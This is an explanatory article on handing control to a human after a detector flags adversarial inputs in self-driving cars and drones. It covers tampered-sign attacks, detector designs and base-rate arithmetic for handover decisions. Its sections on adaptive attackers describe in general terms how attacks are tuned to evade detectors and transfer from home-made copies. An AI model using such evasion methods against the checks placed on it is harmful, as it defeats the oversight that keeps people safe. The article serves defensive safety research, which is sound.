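# Human takeover after automated detection of adversarial inputs in autonomous systems

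## What is being proposed when a detector hands over to a person?

Human takeover after the detection of adversarial inputs is a proposed safety measure for cars, aircraft, drones and other machines that act on sensor data. An adversarial input is a digital or physical input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning system or a sensor err. The machine would carry a detector, separate from the system that does the driving or flying, to estimate whether someone has manipulated an input. When the detector flags an input, the machine would pass the decision or the controls to a person, a step called the handover. The takeover is the person's part of the handover, and it is complete only once the person is acting competently.

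Suppose a car is driving itself at 50 km/h towards a junction where someone has tampered with the stop sign. A person would still recognise the sign, but the car's classifier (the neural network that sorts signs into types) labels it a speed limit, so the car does not plan to brake. The detector flags the same camera image, and the car issues a takeover request by sounding a chime and showing a message on the dashboard. The driver, who has been reading, looks up, checks the road, sees the stop sign, realises that the car is not going to stop, and brakes. Her takeover time runs from the chime to her first deliberate press of the brake pedal. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so if the detector flags the image 40 metres before the stop line, the car will reach the line in under three seconds. Her time budget, which ends when nothing she does can prevent harm, is shorter still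 because the car needs distance to brake.

Tampered signs do fool cars on sale, though much less often than laboratory results had suggested. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States against published attacks that hide signs from a car's sign recognition. In 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, the attack had no effect, yet certain functions failed every time. The attacks often failed partly because these cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have driven past it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. The same memory makes fake signs more effective, since one mistaken recognition is enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition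 Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a later road test in which cars from two leading brands displayed a speed limit or a children-crossing warning in response to fake signs.

### Why add a detector to a system that stays vulnerable?

Researchers have tried to build classifiers that tampering cannot fool, but the results leave gaps. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) points to one defence that at its best still let through a quarter of attacks on a standard set of small images, and that made the classifier significantly worse on untouched ones. Recent driving models are still vulnerable. *AD²* (2026) found that, in simulated drives, manipulating only some of the camera frames was enough to degrade driving badly. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and separately checks whether to trust the input, so a manufacturer can add it to a system that is already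 trained.

Miller and colleagues also argue that knowing about an attack is valuable whether or not the machine can work out the right answer. An operator who knows can block the attacker, consult a person, or switch to cautious behaviour. In their example, a car slows, pulls over, stops and awaits instructions. They also argue that a correct classification has no value to anyone else if the attacker supplied the image and is the only one who will receive the answer. A road sign is different because the people in the car, and those crossing in front of it, need the car to act on what the sign really means. After the detector rejects an image of a stop sign, a person or the system must therefore still recognise the sign, or stop the car anyway.

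*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Bosch's artificial-intelligence research centre, proposes handing over to a person after detection. The researchers attached a small detector network to an existing image classifier. They wrote that detection might help in safety-critical semi-autonomous systems because the system could then disable autonomous operation, request human intervention and warn that someone might be manipulating it. The warning changes the person's task. A driver told only that the car needs help may look for a stalled lorry or a failed camera, while one told that a sign may be false knows to distrust the dashboard display.

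Metzen and colleagues tested their detector on two sets of everyday photographs, and the results were good enough to take the idea seriously. Their experiments involved no vehicle, takeover request or human participant. They mention human intervention once in the introduction and once in the conclusion, where the example is a face-recognition system that calls in a person to verify someone's identity. This seems better read as a reason to build detectors than as a design for a handover. Later detector research has often left the response undeveloped too. For example, *AD²* mentions switching to a backup safe-mode controller as a possible response but leaves it to future work.

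### Answering a question or taking the controls

"Human intervention" can mean two different jobs. A person may take over classification, telling the machine what the input shows so that it can keep driving, or take over control and steer, brake or fly the vehicle.

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) offers the clearest case of resumed classification. Its system runs several slightly different versions of a sign classifier and flags an image when they disagree. In the human-in-the-loop mode, an operator then classifies the flagged sign and the vehicle acts on the operator's label. This raised accuracy on untampered road signs by up to three percentage points, to nearly 100 per cent. But no operator took part. Song and colleagues assumed that the person never makes a classification error, and they attribute the improvement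 to that assumption. They also assumed that the car has already found the sign and cropped the picture around it. If an attack prevents the car from detecting a stop sign, the operator receives no picture to classify.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of resumed control. The guidance sets out a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. In the example, a car's pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car monitors the light level and hands control back to a human driver when the light drops too low. The structure is the same as in the 2017 proposal, except that low light triggers the handover instead of an attacker.

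A person needs a clear picture and a moment's thought to label a sign, but to take the wheel they need to know the car's speed, its position in the lane and what is behind it, and they have to get their hands and feet into place. However, a driver who has the controls can brake for the junction without knowing what misled the car.

A security specialist might have a different job. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, argues that even a perfect detector would benefit from a human analyst who works out what kind of attack is under way and decides how to respond, for instance by cutting off the attacker's access or halting actions based on a corrupted decision. This work is useful, but it takes longer than the three seconds a person might have before the vehicle reaches a junction.

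### Who gets the request, and who has to be ready

The most familiar person to hand control to is the driver in the seat, usually the car's owner, who has an ordinary licence and no special training. A safety driver sits in the same place but is paid to watch a vehicle that is still being tested. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adds the aeroplane pilot and the remote-control centre as others that might receive control. A pilot is highly trained, can check instruments against each other, and may have time to do so in cruise. A drone supervisor watches one or more uncrewed aircraft from the ground and sees only what the data link delivers.

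The newest of these roles is the remote assistant, who answers a vehicle's questions or suggests a path from a distance, usually without steering it. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American operators in February 2026, describes the work as giving approvals or clarifications when the driving system meets a confusing situation. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, says that its assistants advise the vehicle and do not drive it; according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only one US-based team can move a stopped car. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, gave Senator Markey's office a similar account. Tesla is the exception, because its remote operators may take direct control as a last resort, at up to ten miles an hour, as Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reported. So for most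 driverless fleets, a handover today means resumed classification or something close to it. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, published a shared baseline for training these assistants only in August.

The level of automation largely determines which of these people has to be ready. The scale in general use, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Three levels matter here, and Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explained them in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

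- At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout, ready to act with or without notice. She should see the tampered stop sign for herself. A flag is an extra warning.
- At Level 3 the car does all the driving while the system is on, and the human may do other things as long as she responds to a takeover request. The standard calls her the fallback-ready user.
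- At Level 4 the car has to reach safety by itself. Anyone on board is a passenger, and a remote assistant may help but is not the safety net.

The 2017 proposal sounds most like Level 3. Wendling added a condition, though, that makes the proposal much weaker. A Level 3 car cannot hand over the driving in situations that are critical for both safety and time, but has to deal with them itself and hand over afterwards. She noted that German law already took this view. A stop sign 40 metres ahead is such a situation, so a Level 3 car that flags it late should be braking while the chime sounds.

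Level 3 cars are also scarce. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its eyes-off system in this year's revised 7 Series, and expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two revised models. The growth is in "Level 2+" systems, a marketing name for cars in which the human is still fully the driver. Regulators in the United States are also clearing the way for robotaxis with no steering wheel, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), and nobody aboard those could take control. Drivers who look up from a book and take the wheel, as in the example above, are therefore less common than the research literature might suggest.

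### What the proposal assumes

A handover reduces harm only if several things are true together.

- The flag is usually right. At one setting for which Song and colleagues report results, the detector flags 4 per cent of harmless signs, which means a request for every 25 clean signs the car meets. Attacks are rare, so nearly all of those requests would concern signs that nobody had touched. An attack that the detector misses produces no request.

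- The flag comes in time. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, divide a takeover into the request and the driving that follows it, and put the whole at a few seconds in most cases. The detector has to finish its work before that clock even starts.

- The attack does not fool the person as well. Song and colleagues reason that attackers keep their changes too small for people to notice, so a person will still read the sign correctly. That is plausible for someone looking through a windscreen. It is weaker for a remote assistant or a drone supervisor, whose only view may be the manipulated feed. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of walking robots that people operate from a distance, treats the operator as a target in their own right, since an attacker may interfere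 with what the operator's display shows. Reading the sign correctly may also not be enough. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a test in which a Tesla took an altered 35 mph sign for 85 and sped up, and they doubt that an ordinary occupant would have understood why. They suggest a dashboard message giving the car's reason, so that someone on board could spot the mistake and step in.

- The person is attentive and free to act. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers who count on a human fallback to allow for automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever the machine presents. Freedom to act is partly a matter of staffing: in February 2026, by the count in Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

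- The person does better than the machine, or than an automatic stop. Song and colleagues put the condition simply: involving a human pays as long as the human is more accurate. The fair comparison is on flagged inputs, where the machine is at its weakest. On harmless images that had set off their detector, the system's own majority vote was right only about 60 per cent of the time, against nearly 100 per cent on the rest. A person could probably beat that at naming signs. Beating a car that simply brakes and pulls over is harder, and a wrong answer from a person can make matters worse. All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant, but, according to the senator's office, a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

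## How do detectors flag suspicious inputs, and how often are they wrong?

A detector checks for a regularity that ordinary inputs have and attacks tend to break. The check usually produces a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which the detector flags an input. A more sensitive threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags) at the same threshold.

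### A small network attached to the classifier

A classifier processes an image in layers, each turning the previous layer's numbers into more abstract ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small network that branches off one of these layers. To train it, they froze the classifier, made an attacked copy of every training image, and taught the detector to tell the copies from the originals. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that someone has manipulated the image.

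The detector was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that labelled 91.3 per cent of untouched test images correctly. It told attacked images from untouched ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy when the attack had cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30 per cent, and with more than 90 per cent accuracy when the attack had cut it to below 10 per cent. People could see no difference between the attacked and untouched images. Half of the test images were attacked copies, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and a single accuracy figure does not show how many of the errors were false alarms. A detector trained on a stronger attack also recognised a weaker one, but not the other way round.

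Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt this detector and measured missed attacks and false alarms separately. It caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of harmless images. They suggest that researchers always report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. This would make papers comparable, although 1 per cent is still high for a camera that takes 20 or 30 frames a second.

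### Looking for disagreement

Newer detectors mostly look for disagreement between two readings that should match. The easiest way to get a second reading is to alter the image harmlessly and run the same classifier again. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) builds on VisionGuard, a detector that does this by changing the brightness. A real stop sign still looks like a stop sign after the change, but the effect of an attacker's stickers is often fragile, so a large shift in the classifier's probabilities is suspicious. VisionGuard's error rates varied with the classifier it was guarding. With one sign classifier, a threshold that caught 80 per cent of the attacked signs also flagged 19 per cent of the clean ones. With another, the figures were 95 and 4 per cent.

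A driving system also runs several vision programs on the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the outputs of two of them. Object detection draws a labelled box around each car, pedestrian or sign, and instance segmentation marks the exact pixels that belong to each object. The detector counts a box and a marked region as a match if they overlap enough and carry the same label, then scores the whole image. If one program finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, then 60 per cent of the first program's objects and 75 per cent of the second's are matched. The score is the harmonic mean of those shares, 0.67. For one pair of programs, clean images averaged 0.91, and an attack on either program lowered the average to 0.1 or less.

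Chen and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm took 1,000 images from a public collection of driving scenes and used one digital attack method against 11 models in turn. They report results as AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. All 30 pairings of models scored above 85 per cent, and the best reached 99.9. Oddly, the best pairs were models with similar designs. An attack on one also affected the other, but in a different way, so their outputs disagreed strongly. The whole check took 50 milliseconds per image.

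AUC averages over all possible thresholds, and the paper gives no false alarm rate at any particular threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores of clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 99.9 per cent would catch about 98 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

The researchers also tested the detector on the road by driving a test vehicle towards a printed, altered stop sign from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, object detection missed the sign, segmentation still found it, and the detector raised an alert. At 50 km/h, a car would cover 25 metres in 1.8 seconds. The software only logged the alert, so the test did not show how a car or driver would have responded to it.

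*AD²* checks for inconsistencies between images from different cameras and different moments. Its inputs are the images from the left, centre and right cameras at the current moment and a twentieth of a second earlier. The three views overlap, so they should be consistent, and the scene should change only slightly between frames. The network learns from labelled examples what normal agreement looks like, then sorts the current images into four classes: harmless, blurred by an acoustic attack, striped by electromagnetic interference, or containing ghost objects that an attacker has added digitally.

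In CARLA, a driving simulator, the detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no false alarms among the 1,780 harmless ones, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card. The test samples came from a different route than the training samples but contained the same three attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch other attacks. A simpler detector in the same comparison, which measured only image sharpness, correctly identified every blurred image, 12 per cent of the striped ones and none of those with ghost objects. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, describe a similar pattern across the field, where defences tend to work against particular attacks and none covers them all.

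### Checking the camera against other sensors and against physics

A car could also check its camera against radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the camera shows a lorry where the lidar detects empty road, one of them is wrong.

Having a second sensor is not enough. The attacks in *AD²* affected only the cameras, but the driving score of Transfuser, a model that combines camera images with lidar, still fell from 100 to 0.13 under continuous blurring. Transfuser merges the two streams into one description of the scene rather than checking whether they agree.

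Traffic signs are a hard case for this approach because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the camera is the only sensor that can read them, find lane markings or see the colour of a traffic light. Lidar might confirm that a flat plate is on a pole at the junction, but not that the plate says "stop".

Physical plausibility checks test whether an object behaves as its label implies. *AD²* cites an earlier detector meant to catch misclassified objects by their behaviour over time, such as a "person" that moves like a car. Such a check needs a list of labelled objects, which end-to-end driving models may not produce because they go straight from sensor data to steering and braking. It would also do little for the tampered stop sign, because stop signs and speed limit signs are both stationary.

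### Why results fall when the attacker knows about the detector

Most of the figures so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for an input that both fools the classifier and passes the check. There are usually many ways to alter an image so that it fools a classifier. A detector trained on attacks that were not designed to evade it learns the traces those attacks left, and a different alteration may fool the classifier without leaving them. A detector that is itself a neural network is also vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

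When Metzen and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full access to their detector, its accuracy fell close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. They then trained a new version of the detector against such attackers, and its accuracy recovered to above 70 per cent.

Carlini and Wagner later tested ten detectors from seven papers, including this one, and found that an attacker who knew the detector could evade every one of them. Evasion required larger changes to the image. For the Metzen detector, the change grew by about a third. For the most resistant design, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and looks for unstable answers, it grew about fivefold on CIFAR-10. In both cases people still could not see the change. Keeping the detector's details secret helped little. An attacker who knew only the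 type of detector could develop attacks on a home-made copy, and in the test of the Metzen design, such attacks carried over to the real detector between 84 and 98 per cent of the time.

One of the ten detectors had looked good because of a quirk in a standard set of handwritten digits. The pixels around the border of those images are almost always exactly zero, and the detector picked up the slight changes that attacks made to them. On colour photographs, it found no difference between clean and attacked images.

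*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that accurate information about a proprietary defence is harder to get than researchers tend to assume, and that detection slows an attacker down even when it does not stop the attack. The first point seems weaker for a car on sale than for a service behind a company's firewall, because anyone can buy the car and try signs on it in private. *AD²* assumes that attackers do not know of its detector, but it also argues that evading the detector would require producing very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic interference in a noisy environment. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this detector, and the paper leaves it to future work. The argument also does not apply to a printed sign, which an attacker can take as long as needed to prepare.

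### Tramèr's result

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to expect the failures that Carlini and Wagner found in ten early designs. He proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, and researchers have struggled for years to build robust classifiers.

Let ε be an amount of change to an image. A detector is robust up to ε on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the original, and either flags or correctly labels every version altered by at most ε. For the proof, suppose that someone has altered the image by at most ε/2.

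1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it raises no flag, use its label.
2. If it does raise a flag, search all the images within ε/2 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search always finds an image, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label. The procedure therefore always gives the right answer, which makes it a classifier robust up to ε/2. The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

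Tramèr uses the theorem to test whether the results reported for detectors are plausible. It does not prove that good detectors are impossible, and it does not offer a practical way to build a better classifier, because the search in the second step would take far too long to run. The results for one detector, which Miller and colleagues published in 2019, implied 75 per cent accuracy under attack at a certain distance. By the theorem, that detector could be turned into a very slow classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at half the distance, where the best known classifier managed 30 per cent. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a similar breakthrough in classification, and none of their papers mentioned it. Tramèr thinks it much more likely that the detection figures were too high, mainly because most of the researchers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attackers.

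"Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them" shows that detection is easier by a factor of two, measured by how much an input has been altered. The few defences with mathematically guaranteed performance show almost exactly that gap. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 per cent against alterations up to a given size, and one detector had 37 per cent against alterations up to twice that size.

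The argument has a larger gap for road signs. The proof needs a measure of distance in which two small changes made together are no larger than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for a sticker or patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, lacks this property. Tramèr leaves patches as an open question, so his theorem does not rule out a good detector for stickers on a stop sign, though it gives no reason to expect one.

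### Testing since 2017

In response to this criticism, researchers accepted testing against adaptive attackers as the standard, but it proved hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they concluded that attacks must be tailored to each defence by hand. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reported that many evaluations of detectors still used attacks that ignored the detector. It proposes modifying the defence so that a successful attack certainly exists, then checking whether the evaluation finds one. If the evaluation misses it, its failure to break the real defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

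Of the two 2026 detectors, only the multi-task one has faced an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues designed an attack that pushed both vision programs towards the same wrong answer so that they would agree. The average consistency score rose to 0.52, compared with 0.1 under the ordinary attack and 0.91 for clean images, and AUC fell to 95 per cent. The researchers call that AUC "still very high", but on the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the detector would catch only about half of the attacks at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The attack still cut object detection from 29.8 to 1.2 on a standard accuracy score. Chen and colleagues designed both the attack and the detector, and the 13 earlier defences had looked safe when their own designers attacked them.

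### From errors per frame to errors per sign

Papers usually count errors per image, but a car sees the same sign in many frames, so the chance of a false alarm at each sign also depends on whether errors in those frames are independent. Suppose a clean stop sign stays in view for three seconds, the camera takes 20 frames a second, and the detector falsely flags 1 per cent of frames. If errors in the 60 frames were independent and a single flag sounded a chime, the driver would hear a false alarm at 45 per cent of such signs. If a lasting cause, such as glare or faded paint, set off the detector in every frame or in none, the figure would be 1 per cent.

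*AD²* raised no false alarms in 1,780 samples, but at 95 per cent confidence its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17 per cent. At 20 frames a second, that would mean about two false flags a minute. The second-best detector in the comparison mislabelled 2.5 per cent of harmless frames, or one every two seconds at the same frame rate.

One remedy is to wait for several flags. Kaur and colleagues tried this on real signs, which they filmed with a smartphone at 30 frames a second while approaching from about 15 metres. Their detector flags a sign only if at least half of the recent frames look attacked. They prove that this vote is more accurate than a single frame if the single-frame detector is right more than half the time, the vote covers enough frames, and errors in different frames are independent.

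On clean stop signs, the false alarm rate was 12.6 per cent for single frames, 11.4 per cent with a vote over 10 frames, 9.6 per cent over 30, and 7 per cent over all earlier frames. If the errors had been independent, a vote over 10 frames would have cut the rate to below 1 per cent, so they were strongly correlated, as expected when neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same light. Voting worked better on other signs, and a vote over 30 frames eliminated false alarms on clean yield signs. However, a vote over all earlier frames caught only 83.3 per cent of attacks on yield signs, compared with 86.3 per cent for single frames.

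The car also keeps moving while the detector collects frames. Thirty frames at this rate take a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. The videos lasted 12 seconds on average, so the camera covered its 15 metres at about walking pace. A car at 50 km/h would cover that distance in just over a second, too little time to collect the long run of frames that gave the best results.

How long a detector can safely wait before flagging an attack depends on how the car uses its images. Many driving systems include a tracker, which remembers an object for a few frames after the camera software loses it. In *Weighted Average Precision*, Li and Velipasalar (2020) argue that an attack shorter than the tracker's memory does no harm, so their detector counts an attack only if it lasts longer than that. This removes many needless flags, but it relies on the tracker. In the simulations in *AD²*,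 attacks on as few as two frames a second led to hazardous driving in end-to-end models. A majority vote over 20 frames would have missed an attack on so few frames.

### A flag does not give the right answer

Even when a detector correctly flags a sign, it doesn't identify what the sign really means, as Metzen and colleagues acknowledge of their own detector. Tramèr's construction would use a robust detector to recover the sign's label, but no car could finish the required search in time.

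Some detectors show where in the image the problem is. They can do this when object detection and segmentation disagree about a stop sign, for example, but the disagreement doesn't show which program is right. In the road test by Chen and colleagues, segmentation was right because the attack had targeted object detection. An attack on segmentation could have the opposite result. Li and Velipasalar suggest responding to a flag by either asking a human to take control or going back to what the tracker predicted before the attack began. The tracker can help if the car had already recognised the sign correctly, but not if the sign was false from the moment it came into view.

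The detector in *AD²* also identifies the type of attack, which could help in deciding whom to ask. For example, a blurred camera image is a reason to ask the driver rather than a remote assistant.

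## When is a flag a good enough reason to hand over?

A flag raises the probability that someone has tampered with an input, but that alone doesn't justify a handover. The flag may be false, and a driver who takes over from a car that was working properly can cause a crash. Whether handovers reduce harm overall depends on how often flags are right, and on how well the car and the driver each perform during attacks and false alarms.

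Engineers have long divided work between people and machines by comparing expected value. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, did this to decide whether a person or an automatic system should watch for failures. Their criterion requires the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the prior probability of a failure, and the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones. The same reasoning applies after a detector has flagged an input.

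### The decision rule

The comparison needs seven numbers:

- q is the probability that an attack is under way, given the flag.
- mₐ is the probability that the machine causes harm if it carries on during a flagged attack.
- m₀ is the probability that the machine causes harm if it carries on after a false alarm.
- hₐ is the probability of harm if the person takes over during a flagged attack. It covers everything that can go wrong, such as reacting late or believing the false sign.
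- h₀ is the probability of harm if the person takes over after a false alarm, for instance by braking hard in front of another car.
- k is the cost of the interruption itself, even if all goes well: lost time, annoyance, or a remote assistant's wages.
- L is the loss from harm, in the same units as k.

If the machine carries on, the expected loss is L × [q mₐ + (1 − q) m₀]. If it hands over, the expected loss is L × [q hₐ + (1 − q) h₀] + k. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by L shows that handing over is better when

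**q(mₐ − hₐ) > (1 − q)(h₀ − m₀) + k/L**

The left side is the harm that the person prevents in attacks, weighted by the chance that this is one. On the right is the extra harm that the person causes in false alarms, weighted by the chance of a false alarm, plus the cost of interrupting them as a fraction of the loss from harm. (Using one L for every kind of harm is a simplification. If a handover tends to turn fatal crashes into minor ones, each probability needs its own loss.)

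mₐ and m₀ have to be estimated from flagged inputs, which may differ a lot from ordinary ones. Song and colleagues found that a machine can be unusually error-prone on the harmless inputs that set off its detector, which raises m₀ and favours a handover. But a detector may also flag tampering that would not have fooled the car, which lowers mₐ.

### How rare attacks make most flags false

The value of q depends on the base rate of attacks, π, the detection rate, d, and the false alarm rate, f. Bayes' theorem gives

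q = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The probability that a flag indicates a real attack is the share of encounters in which the detector flags a real attack, divided by the share in which it flags anything.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through this calculation for software that detects intruders on computer networks. It starts with the example of a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, much lower than most people guess, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones.

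Axelsson imagined a computer installation that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of which were affected by two intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records would leave a third of its alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real. He doubted that any detector could achieve a rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He also expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all of them.

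Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will precede a collision, even if the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate. Flags for adversarial inputs have the same problem, and attacks on road signs are presumably rarer than collisions.

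### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one encounter in 100,000 is an attack, where an encounter is one car's approach to one sign, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of attacks. If its false alarm rate is 1 per cent, the probability q that a flagged encounter is an attack is about 0.1 per cent. If its false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, q is about 49 per cent.

Suppose also that mₐ = 0.5, hₐ = 0.1, h₀ = 0.001, m₀ = 0.0001 and k = 0. The person is then five times safer than the machine in an attack but ten times more dangerous in a false alarm, although the person's risk in a false alarm is still only one in a thousand. Handing over is worthwhile if 0.4q > 0.0009(1 − q), that is, if q exceeds about 0.22 per cent. The value of q is below this threshold for the 1 per cent detector and well above it for the one-in-100,000 detector.

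Ten million encounters include 100 attacks, and either detector flags 95 of them. Handing over in those 95 cases prevents 38 crashes (95 × 0.4). The 1 per cent detector also raises about 100,000 false alarms, and handing over each time causes 90 extra crashes (100,000 × 0.0009). Acting on its flags leads to 52 more crashes than ignoring them. The one-in-100,000 detector raises about 100 false alarms, which add less than a tenth of a crash.

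With these numbers, handovers are worthwhile only if the false alarm rate is below about 0.42 per cent, or one false alarm in every 237 harmless encounters. The lowest false alarm rate on clean stop signs in the smartphone tests described earlier was 7 per cent.

The break-even value of q moves with the driver's performance as follows, with mₐ, m₀ and k unchanged.

| | h₀ = 0.0002 | h₀ = 0.001 | h₀ = 0.01 |
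|---|---|---|---|
| hₐ = 0.1 | 0.025% | 0.22% | 2.4% |
| hₐ = 0.3 | 0.05% | 0.45% | 4.7% |
| hₐ = 0.45 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 17% |

The driver's risk in a false alarm, h₀, matters much more than the driver's risk in an attack, hₐ, unless hₐ is close to mₐ. Because attacks are rare, the break-even value is roughly proportional to h₀ − m₀, the extra danger of a needless takeover. If h₀ falls to 0.0002, even the 1 per cent detector is worth acting on, and this remains true if hₐ triples to 0.3. If hₐ reaches 0.5, the driver is no safer than the machine in an attack, and no detector would justify a handover. Designers might therefore save more people by making needless takeovers gentler than by training drivers to spot attacks.

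The harm from interruptions raises the break-even value further. If that harm, k, is a thousandth of L, the value in the original example roughly doubles, to 0.47 per cent.

### Adding an automatic stop

The car may also be able to stop by itself. Let sₐ and s₀ be the probabilities of harm from an automatic stop with and without an attack, and let kₛ be the loss that stopping causes apart from any harm. The expected loss from stopping is L × [q sₐ + (1 − q) s₀] + kₛ, and the best of the three actions is the one with the lowest expected loss.

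Stopping carries some risk because a car behind may not expect the braking. Suppose that sₐ = 0.05 and s₀ = 0.002, and leave out the harm from interruption and delay. Carrying on is best if q is below 0.22 per cent, handing over is best between 0.22 and about 2 per cent, and stopping is best above that. In the example, the car should ignore flags from the 1 per cent detector and stop when the one-in-100,000 detector raises one, so neither detector leads to a handover.

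A handover is thus best for flags that are too credible to ignore but not credible enough to justify a sudden stop. That range depends on the road. On a fast road, where needless stops are more dangerous, with s₀ at 0.01, it extends up to a q of about 15 per cent. On a quiet street, s₀ might be only 0.0005, and stopping would be better than handing over at every value of q.

### The reject option

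The theory of when a machine should decline to answer began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimal rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

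*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should reject an input when the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less. For example, if asking a person is a twentieth as bad as making an error, the machine should answer only when it is more than 95 per cent sure.

Chow's rule is a special case of the handover rule in which the person never causes harm. With hₐ and h₀ both zero, the inequality becomes q mₐ + (1 − q) m₀ > k/L, so the machine should hand over whenever its probability of causing harm exceeds the relative burden of asking. The 90 extra crashes in the example disappear, and if asking also imposes no burden, every flag justifies a handover. Research that assumes a perfect operator makes this simplification, which hides the main harm from false alarms.

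In practice, few people could say how many needless handover alerts are as bad as one crash. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also analyses two versions of the problem that don't require this comparison. An engineer can cap the error rate on what the machine keeps and hand over as few inputs as possible, or set the share of inputs the machine must keep and minimise the errors among them.

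Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class of object. An attack can make such an error very large. For example, tampering with a stop sign may cause the classifier to label it a speed limit sign with near certainty, and a rule based on the classifier's confidence would then accept the input.

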